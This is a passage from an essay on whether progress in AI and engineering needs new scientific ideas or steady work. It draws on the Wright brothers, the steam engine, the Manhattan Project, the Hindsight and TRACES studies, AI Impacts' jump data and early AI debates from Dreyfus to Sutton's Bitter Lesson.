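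The program may have been using something more ordinary. Campolo and Crawford note that deep learning systems commonly pick up on accidental patterns in their training pictures, such as the backgrounds. People choose which pictures to post on a dating site, so a program might learn from grooming or pose without detecting anything about face shape. Researchers could test for that, but talk of superhuman perception gives them little reason to try.

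Campolo and Crawford are less convincing when they suggest that admitting ignorance is itself the problem. Russell was telling the truth, and Yudkowsky's convention requires researchers to make such admissions. A company that doesn't know how its product works can still be held to account for selling it. Their evidence is also limited to what researchers and journalists have said, so it can't show whether any court or regulator has let a company off because its system was mysterious.

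The objection to the word "magic" is stronger when advertisers use it. *(Un)making AI Magic* (Lupetti and Murray-Rust, 2024) collects examples from companies that sell AI products. The design company Figma had a set of AI tools called Magician, with the slogan "Every little thing it does is magic", and the video company Runway offered "AI Magic Tools". Yudkowsky and Marcello said "magic" to remind themselves of work they had yet to do, but customers who see the word on a product cannot tell whether anyone understands the step it stands for.

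## Have engineers solved hard problems without new science?

People can rarely tell in advance whether a gap in a plan needs more work or a new idea. It is easier to tell once the gap has been filled, and engineers have a longer record of filling such gaps than AI researchers do.

### The Wright brothers

When Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, took up flying in 1899, other people had already worked out much of what an airplane needs. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, had published tables of the lift he measured on curved wings. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-powered model for three-quarters of a mile in 1896, according to the blog Truth in Aviation History (2014). Designers also had a formula for lift, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The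 Wright Story* gives as

$$L = C_L \times k \times S \times V^2$$

Here $L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ the wing area in square feet and $V$ the speed of the air in miles per hour. The lift coefficient $C_L$ depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took it from Lilienthal's tables. Smeaton's coefficient, $k$, converts the speed of the air into a pressure. The standard value was 0.005, which later writers had derived from a 1759 paper on water wheels and windmills by the English engineer John Smeaton.

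The Wrights designed their 1901 glider with these values. According to NASA, it should have lifted its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, with its wings at a 5-degree angle. It barely lifted itself, and only at a much steeper angle. The brothers measured about a third of the lift they had predicted.

They concluded from their flights that $k$ was nearer 0.0033, and the modern value is 0.00326. Since lift is proportional to $k$, the correction reduces the predicted lift of any wing at any speed to 0.0033/0.005, or 66 percent, of the old figure, so the 250 pounds become 165. But the actual lift was about a third of 250 pounds, or 83, so something else had halved the remaining lift. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* likewise notes that the new coefficient did not account for the whole shortfall.

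The Wright brothers suspected that Lilienthal's tables were wrong. They mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a freely turning wheel on the front of a bicycle and pedaled to make a wind. If the tables were right, the forces on the two should have balanced, but the wheel turned. The bicycle was too crude for measurement, so they built a wind tunnel. According to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, its parts included an old grinder, scraps of wood, and balances made from hacksaw blades and wire.

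One of the balances compared the lift on a model wing with the push of the same wind on small flat plates. Both forces are proportional to $k$ and $V^2$, so those factors cancel, and the angle at which the balance came to rest gave $C_L$ directly. By mid-December 1901 the Wrights had found that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, but they had applied them to a wing that was shorter, broader and flatter than his. After testing up to 200 shapes, they gave their 1902 glider wings about six times as long as they were wide, instead of about three times, and it flew much as they had calculated.

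The Wright brothers' work on lift was not new science. According to Truth in Aviation History, Langley had already arrived at 0.0033 for the Smeaton coefficient, a number used to calculate lift, so the right value existed before the Wrights needed it. They added careful measurement and checked their results in the air. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company says the brothers were the first to verify laboratory results with flight tests.

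The Wrights also had to decide how an airplane should keep its balance. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compares their design with Langley's in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times). Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wrights'. He designed an airplane that would stay level by itself, and in late 1903 it fell into the Potomac River. Mukunda says it fell because Langley's models didn't scale. Doubling every dimension of an airplane multiplies its wing area by four and its weight by eight, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much.

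The Wrights knew from bicycles that a rider can control an unstable machine by constantly correcting it. The pilot controlled their airplane with cables that twisted the wings to bank it, a movable surface in front that raised or lowered the nose, and a rudder. On December 17, 1903, nine days after Langley's last attempt, they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

The wind tunnel supports the view that known methods are enough, but Langley's failure complicates it. He enlarged a model that worked, and the larger version failed. The Wrights succeeded partly because they thought of control differently, which was a new idea in airplane design but required no discovery about nature. The German physicist Ludwig Prandtl did not publish a mathematical explanation of why long, narrow wings work better until 1918.

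### The steam engine

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston into the partial vacuum. Newcomen depended on fairly recent science, since experimenters had shown only in the mid-1600s how hard the air presses. But he built the engine more than a hundred years before anyone had a theory of how much work a given amount of heat could do.

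Builders improved the engine anyway. They rated it by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. A bushel holds about a billion foot-pounds of energy, so an engine with a duty of 10 million turns 1 percent of it into work. The engineer John Smeaton measured a group of Newcomen engines in 1769 and found an average duty of about 5.6 million. He built a small test engine, varied one part at a time, and then designed a full-size engine that reached about 9.5 million. James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, noticed that the cold spray chilled the cylinder on every stroke, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel, and his engines reached about 20 million. By around 1830 the best engines in Cornish mines, which used higher-pressure steam, had passed 80 million.

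Engineers made this roughly fifteenfold improvement through measurement, comparisons between engines and, in Watt's case, a very good idea. They didn't know how much more improvement was possible.

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, argued in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824) that no heat engine can be more efficient than an ideal one working between the same two temperatures, whether it uses steam, air or alcohol vapor. His ideal engine takes heat from something hot, passes heat to something cold, and can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. A more efficient engine could drive the ideal one backwards, returning all the heat to the hot side with work left over. Together, the two engines could produce work forever without fuel, which Carnot took to be impossible.

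Carnot thought of heat as an indestructible fluid, which was wrong, and the physicists Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) repaired the argument around 1850. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 40°C (313) can convert at most 16 percent. Steam at 180°C raises the limit to 31 percent.

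Carnot's theory implied that engineers could raise an engine's maximum efficiency by making the hot side hotter, but not by replacing steam with another fluid at the same temperatures. An engine run backwards is a refrigerator or a heat pump, and Thomson proposed heating buildings that way in 1852. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel, a German engineer, tried to build an engine as close as possible to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up much of the plan, but his 1897 engine converted about 26 percent of the fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the day.

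So engineers worked for over a century with a solution they couldn't explain, much as people who use deep learning do now. They needed the theory to find the limit and to design new kinds of machine.

### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about every process then known. In 1932 physicists in his laboratory had split atoms by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than it released.

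Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and began to think about neutrons, which physicists had discovered only in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Szilard imagined an element that gives out two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. Those two would release four, then eight, and after 80 doublings one neutron would have caused about $2^{81}$, or 2.4 × 10²⁴, reactions. That is nearly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

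Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, although he didn't know which element would sustain one. His "some element" was a useful placeholder, like the gene, because anyone could test a candidate by firing neutrons at it and counting how many came out. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and he was wrong about both.

The answer came from people who weren't looking for it. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus, so neutrons chipping small pieces off uranium could not explain the result. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. Each fission released around 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts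 per atom in a chemical explosion. By the spring of 1939 several groups, including Szilard's, had shown that fission also released more neutrons than it used up.

Almost all the remaining work was expensive. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a fast chain reaction, and it's chemically the same as the rest. One way to separate them is to pump uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Each barrier raises the ratio of light to heavy molecules by at most 0.43 percent. Reaching 90 percent uranium-235 means raising that ratio by a factor of about 1,240, which would take more than 1,600 perfect barriers in a row. Real barriers separate the molecules much less effectively, so even more are needed.

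Mukunda cites a calculation by historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, made up 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's nearly $2 billion cost. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had depended on its scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

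The laboratory's 4 percent share of the cost does not measure how much it mattered, though. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from the reactors split spontaneously too often for the simplest bomb design, and they had to invent another. The discovery of fission hardly appears in the budget, because two chemists made it on a laboratory bench. In 1933 no government could have built a bomb however much it spent, but by 1942 the US government could get most of the way by spending money. Fission could have been discovered earlier, since Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 but misread the results.

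### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Anyone can pick three examples to suit an argument. In the 1960s two US government agencies tried to avoid this problem by counting cases, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know whether the money had been useful. The *Project Hindsight Final Report* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The teams looked for technology in each that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the equipment's engineers where each idea came from, then asked whoever the engineers named, and so on until they reached the originator. Each "event" in the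 trail was a novel idea together with the work that first tested it.

The teams documented 710 events and guessed that a more thorough search would have found two to three times as many. Sherwin and Isenson, who led the project, classified 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent, or about two events, came from undirected science, in which researchers choose their own questions and report to other scientists. Defense sources paid for 95 percent of the events. If defense money had been no more likely than other money to produce useful ideas, the figure would have been about 60 percent.

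The final report also shows that plans often had gaps. The Department started developing the Bullpup missile, the C-141 aircraft and the Lance missile after receiving mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41 percent of the events for the Lance took place after development had begun, as did about 60 percent for the Minuteman II missile. Engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience. They filled the gaps as they went along, and the improvement came mostly from combining many modest advances, only about a tenth of which had existed when the older equipment was designed.

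Supporters of basic research objected before the results were released. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg in *Science*, an early version concluded that the contribution of recent undirected research "was very small". After the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office expressed concern, the project rewrote the passage to say that recent research contributed most when it was "oriented".

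The NSF, which pays for much of the undirected research in the United States, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute. TRACES (1968) followed five innovations back as far as the 1850s and found that about 70 percent of the key events in their development were "nonmission" research, done to gain knowledge rather than solve a practical problem.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
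| Paid for by | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 weapons and other military equipment | Magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, matrix isolation |
| What it traced | Improvements over an earlier model | The whole innovation |
| How far back | 1945 | The 1850s |
| Research without a practical aim | 0.3 percent of events | About 70 percent of events |

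Most of the difference comes from how far back each study looked. Ferrites are magnetic ceramics that early computers used for memory. Their history in TRACES starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, is busiest in the 1930s and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s. Hindsight's 1945 cutoff would have excluded most of that history and kept the engineering at the end. Across all five TRACES innovations, nonmission research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, just outside the period that Hindsight covered. *Revisiting the scientometric conceptualization of impact and its measurement* (2018) also points out that TRACES reached the underlying science only by going back well beyond 20 years.

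How far back a study looks can greatly change how much credit it gives undirected research. Suppose an invention of 1965 rests on seven pieces of undirected research from the 1930s and three pieces of directed work from the 1950s. A study that correctly counts contributions from 1900 onward will find that 70 percent came from undirected research, while one that correctly counts from 1945 onward will find that none did.

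The choice of cases also affected the results. When the Hindsight teams compared a missile with the previous missile, they left out everything the two had in common, such as Newton's laws and most of electronics. Sherwin and Isenson knew this and discussed comparing a military radio of 1966 with one of 1916, but decided that the history would be much harder to reconstruct because almost every part was different. TRACES avoided this problem, but its long window biases it toward curiosity-driven research, because historians can trace nearly any invention back to somebody's curiosity if they go back far enough. Neither study counted the undirected research that led nowhere, so neither can show what a government gets for an extra dollar spent on such research.

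Counting events also gives each one equal weight. The transistor, one of the few Hindsight events from basic science, changed almost all later electronics but counted as much as a better mine casing. The final report warned against taking its findings as a rejection of fundamental research, and said that people who didn't know wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor.

The studies are therefore compatible. Engineers trying to improve an existing technology will probably succeed within 20 years through directed work on many small problems. That kind of technology usually depends on older research that nobody did in order to create it.

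### Sudden jumps in technology

If breakthroughs drive technology, progress should sometimes jump ahead of its trend. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps to judge whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it is. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and someone now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

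The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained one equal to more than a hundred years. The 88 jumps it found came from 63 events. Many of the jumps are doubtful because the earlier trend was too irregular to extrapolate, and only ten events caused a clear jump of more than a century. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these rates are roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Even so, large, clear jumps accounted for only 14 percent of the progress in a trend on average.

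Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through the ten events and suggests what lay behind most of them.

| Event | Jump, in years of earlier progress | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (height) | Over 1,000 | Start of a rapid run of pyramid building |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 (message speed) | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s (ship size) | About 400 | The ambition of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
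| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 (message speed) | 1,335 | New cable, after the first had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude) | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris and gave up accuracy for range |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed) | 351 | Airplanes finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 (span) | Over 100 | A very valuable crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
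| Nuclear weapons, 1945 (energy per weight) | About 7,000 | Fission, a chain-reaction threshold and huge spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 (speed) | About 500 | Rockets finally had the range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 (temperature) | 140 | A new class of materials |

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed directly from a recent discovery about nature. Physicists had understood the theory of superconductors to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, but the 1987 material superconducted above 90. Grace judged the causes informally, and lists as an open question whether jumps come more from "insights" than from "turning known cranks of progress".

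Transatlantic flight shows how speed can jump without any breakthrough at the time. The Wrights' 1903 airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as a record-setting ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But airplanes couldn't cross until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, came after 16 years of steady improvement and was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who had followed airplane speeds and ranges would have expected the jump.

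The size of a jump also depends on which trend the forecaster extends. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend for warships, which had been growing faster than exponentially.

Important ideas often produce no sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not put the decline in US syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend, partly because an unpleasant but effective treatment already existed. In AI, it found that the ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-labeling contest and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the contest's earlier results, though there were only two years of those to compare it with.

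## What did earlier AI researchers think was missing?

AI researchers have argued in print about missing ideas since the 1950s. Several named tasks they expected existing methods to fail at, so later readers can check who was right.

### Simon's forecast and Dreyfus's reply

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. A year later he and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that computers could gain the problem-solving power they still lacked with "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

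In a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared such claims with results. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the group's chess program in 35 moves. A reviewer had praised another program for finding a geometrical proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and that historians credited the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

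Dreyfus found a similar history in game playing, problem solving and translation. Researchers quickly succeeded with easy cases, announced that the rest would follow, and then made little further progress. A leading AI anthology had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first person to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon.

In Dreyfus's image, a climber gets closer to the moon with every branch but can't tell from his speed that the tree has a top. Dreyfus was right that early success is weak evidence of later success. But the image doesn't show whether a particular AI method has such a limit, so he needed another argument for that.

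Dreyfus drew on records of chess players thinking aloud. One player first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, then worked through moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. But the AI researchers Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, too few to find the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus concluded that a dim awareness of the whole board, which he called fringe consciousness, had drawn the player's attention to the rook. He argued that a program without it would have to count out far too many possibilities.

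Language seemed even harder. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A program that must settle all the other words before it can settle any one of them can't settle any. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem by making each meaning only as definite as the situation requires, and that a digital computer can't do this because it works with discrete, unambiguous items. His table of intelligent activities lists "None" as the kind of program that could translate a natural language.

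Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got mercury out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Physicists eventually made gold from lead, but only by changing the atomic nucleus. Dreyfus expected that handling language would likewise require an entirely different kind of machine from the digital computer.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake about translation. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. He had written that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was fair in 1965, but also that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

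He was closer to the truth about language. Programmers who wrote explicit rules for word meanings never escaped the circle. A transformer escapes it because attention revises all the words together, so no word's meaning has to be settled first. Dreyfus even quoted a good description of such a system by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had wondered about a computer that worked "in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components had no simple, easily described functions. Dreyfus assumed that it couldn't be digital, but engineers now run neural networks of this kind on digital chips. So the field lacked a concept in 1965, but it didn't need a new kind of computer.

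### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's university research, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. His survey appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

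Lighthill singled out the field's failure to recognize the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of its disappointments. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. To look one move ahead for each side, a program must consider about 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, and each further move by either player multiplies that number by 35.

| Half-moves ahead | Positions to examine | Fewest positions with pruning |
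|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |

A computer a thousand times faster sees only about two half-moves further, which is why Lighthill thought that faster machines would help so little.

The last column shows the effect of alpha-beta pruning, a technique that programmers already used by then. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers another move and finds a reply that lets the opponent capture its queen. It can reject that move without looking at the other 34 replies, because it already has a better one. If the program always examines the strongest moves first, pruning roughly doubles the depth it can reach, though the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

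Lighthill found that programs did well only when programmers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one problem. He gave the example of chess, where the best programs played like English county club players, and he credited even that to the people who had worked out how to score a position. He admired a celebrated program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which could hold a typed conversation about colored blocks on an imaginary table. But he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its method to a much wider range of subjects, and nobody ever did extend it very far.

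Lighthill also wrote that most students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and use a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and they were right. But he was wrong to call the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s neural networks were reading millions of American checks a day.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that Lighthill had condemned the basic research that both practical automation and models of the brain depended on. British funders still lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

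John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had given AI its name, disagreed with Lighthill. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. But he agreed that something important was missing. He expected a master-level chess program would need to recognize the patterns that players call chess ideas, divide a position into parts, solve the parts separately and combine the results. A good Go program would certainly need to do this.

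McCarthy had also expected programs to play much better chess by 1978. He bet £250 against David Levy, a Scottish chess master who said in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. None did, and McCarthy lost the bet.

### McCarthy and Moravec on computing power

Hans Moravec, a graduate student in McCarthy's laboratory, thought that the field mainly lacked computing power. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. He assumed that the eye and brain process ten images a second, each of about a million points, and apply roughly a thousand simple operations to every image, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Even with a generous allowance for clever programming,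 he estimated that matching human vision would take about 100,000 PDP-10s. He thought that the electronics industry could close the gap in a decade.

He supported this with the history of flight. He wrote that flying with too little power is "heartbreakingly difficult", but that with enough power a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics after flying some bad airplanes. One of his examples of too little power was Samuel Langley's steam-driven aircraft. This was a poor example, because Langley's 1903 airplane had far more power than the Wrights' and still failed.

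In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely impractical. McCarthy called this "simply false," reasoning that if only speed were missing, a slow computer should be able to do the same work slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one large picture as thoroughly as the brain does, and a newer model would need nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision on a single picture.

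It was a good test, and nobody could pass it in 1976, but it covers only the computing needed to run a program, not the computing needed to find one. AlexNet, a 2012 image-labeling network, takes about 1.4 billion operations to label one photograph. A machine doing a million operations a second, roughly the speed Moravec gave for the PDP-10, would need 23 minutes, if it had enough memory. Training AlexNet took around 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the same machine more than 15,000 years.

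McCarthy and Moravec were each right about half of the problem. A 1976 computer was fast enough to recognize objects with the right program, as McCarthy believed. But researchers would have needed far more computing power to find that program by training a network. Moravec had expected power to help in roughly this way, by letting people compare schemes through experiment. Researchers would also have needed backpropagation, which became widely known only ten years later.

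Moravec and McCarthy both kept their positions. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that the "hardware is sufficient" view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. McCarthy (2004) wrote in lecture slides that a thousandfold increase in speed, more hand-written facts or bigger neural networks would not be enough for human-level AI. He thought it most likely needed fundamental new ideas and might take five years or 500.

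He thought machines lacked a way to cope with facts that nobody had listed in advance. His example was a physics puzzle about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the ground and the roof. But you could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. The common-sense knowledge that might help is unlimited, so a machine has to be able to take in new facts without anyone redesigning it.

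Pretrained language models can largely do this, since a user can simply tell them a new fact. The barometer story is a poor test of them because it is famous and appears in their training text. McCarthy said that neural networks should succeed eventually if they took "a more general approach", and pretraining was arguably that approach. But he also said that making them bigger wouldn't be enough, and size turned out to matter a great deal.

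### No single trick

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory with McCarthy, came to doubt that there was any single idea to find. In his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asked what magical trick makes people intelligent, and answered that "the trick is that there is no trick". He thought a mind consists of many small processes, none intelligent on its own, and that its power comes from their variety.

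Minsky's opening example was a child stacking blocks. He imagined a process called Builder, which only switches on three others, one to choose where the tower goes, one to add blocks and one to decide when to stop. The process that adds blocks calls on others to find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Finding a block requires vision and grasping it requires control of the hand, and these abilities break down further into steps that no longer seem mysterious. No single process contains the skill of building towers. Dennett thought that theorists who assume a clever agent in an explanation should replace it in this way with many stupid ones.

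Rodney Brooks took a similar view in *AI: Great Expectations* (1988), a column for factory engineers. He had once explained an AI method in detail to a group from industry, and their technical leader exclaimed, "But that's not intelligence!", objecting that it was only a computer program that solved the problem. Brooks answered that there was nothing else to see, and that "there is no magic in AI". He doubted that intelligence had a single key, and expected researchers to work out its component processes one at a time over decades.

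On this view the field was missing very many modest ideas and had no reason to wait for a great one. That was reasonable in 1988, when every working program did one thing. It fits the later history less well, because a single training procedure now produces one network that can translate, write programs and answer questions about Frisbees. Such a network could well contain thousands of specialized processes, as Minsky's view suggests, but its developers didn't design them one by one.

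### Cyc

Douglas Lenat believed the missing ingredient was knowledge. His doctoral program, the Automated Mathematician, started in 1976 with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered numbers and primes, then ran out of worthwhile things to do. Lenat concluded that programs of this kind exhaust what their programmers put into them, and that a machine would need a vast stock of ordinary knowledge before it could keep learning on its own.

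In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He mainly wanted the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume every reader already has. For example, people understand the sentence "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zurich" because they know mountains don't fly. Lenat's staff wrote such facts in a formal logical language, and an inference program combined them to reach conclusions that nobody had entered.

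Lenat set out the theory with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Their paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* proposed the Knowledge Principle, that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. It also proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, that a program in an unexpected situation needs to fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant subjects. Existing expert systems could do neither. Lenat liked to point out that a medical program given a description of a rusty old car might diagnose measles.

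They published a fuller version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, with a three-stage plan. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to understand ordinary text, a point they expected to reach in the mid-1990s. It would then learn mostly by reading. Once it reached the limits of what people had written down, it would run experiments and make discoveries of its own.

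The journal printed a long reply by Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, called *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. Smith agreed that an intelligent system needs a great deal of knowledge. But he complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from this broad claim to a detailed procedure, a particular format for entering millions of facts, and had said almost nothing about what lay between them.

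Smith listed questions that he thought belonged in the gap. He asked whether the meaning of a stored sentence depends on who uses it, where and when, and whether separate sentences can hold everything worth knowing or a mind also needs images and other continuous forms. He also asked whether an intelligent system must have a body and act in the world. For example, a person who reads "The bank is open" on a door knows that it refers to this branch, today, and can tell when the sign is out of date. Storing the sentence in a database doesn't supply any of that. Encyclopedias work because their readers already have the skills that Cyc was supposed to acquire.

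In the terms used for Yngve's translation plan, Smith was saying that the diagram had no box for the difficult step, and that nobody had explained how knowledge produced intelligence. Philosophers had long discussed Smith's questions without producing a machine. Lenat and Feigenbaum reasonably answered that AI is an empirical science and that researchers should test their ideas on large problems.

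Lenat then carried out the test. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had used a person-century of work and that its staff had entered about a million axioms by hand, or five an hour at 2,000 working hours a year. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, after around $200 million in spending and 2,000 person-years of work. It was expected to switch to learning by reading in the mid-1990s, but it did not. Lenat's company, Cycorp, survived by selling fairly conventional systems for managing data and applying rules, first largely to the military and intelligence agencies and later to businesses. Cyc never distinguished itself on a public benchmark, and it had shown no sign of general intelligence by the time Lenat died in 2023.

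This is good evidence that tens of millions of hand-written facts don't set off the process Lenat expected, though he could have said that the threshold was higher. Language models also count against his plan, which assumed that a program had to know a great deal before it could learn by reading. They started with no knowledge and learned by predicting text. The Breadth Hypothesis has held up rather well, because these models owe much of their usefulness to how many subjects they cover. Smith's questions about meaning remain mostly open, and developers have made a lot of progress without answering them.

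### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thought AI researchers had repeatedly made Lenat's kind of mistake. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in seventy years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that uses much more computation does better.

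His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when IBM's Deep Blue used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In a US government speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs containing facts about words and the human vocal tract lost to a statistical method that used more computation and less knowledge of speech. Vision researchers designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, then replaced them with networks that learned their own.

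Sutton's explanation was that computing gets exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. Suppose expert knowledge makes a chess program play as well as it would on a computer ten times as fast. If computing power doubles every two years, a program without that knowledge will catch up in less than seven years, so the advantage is real but lasts for about one research project.

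Sutton's argument left room for new ideas, since he wrote that massive computation became useful once "a means was found to put it to good use". He recommended looking for methods that keep improving as computing power grows, and named search and learning as the two that seem to do so without limit. He agreed with Minsky that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, but drew the opposite conclusion, that researchers should build only the methods by which a machine discovers those contents, because nobody could ever write them all down.

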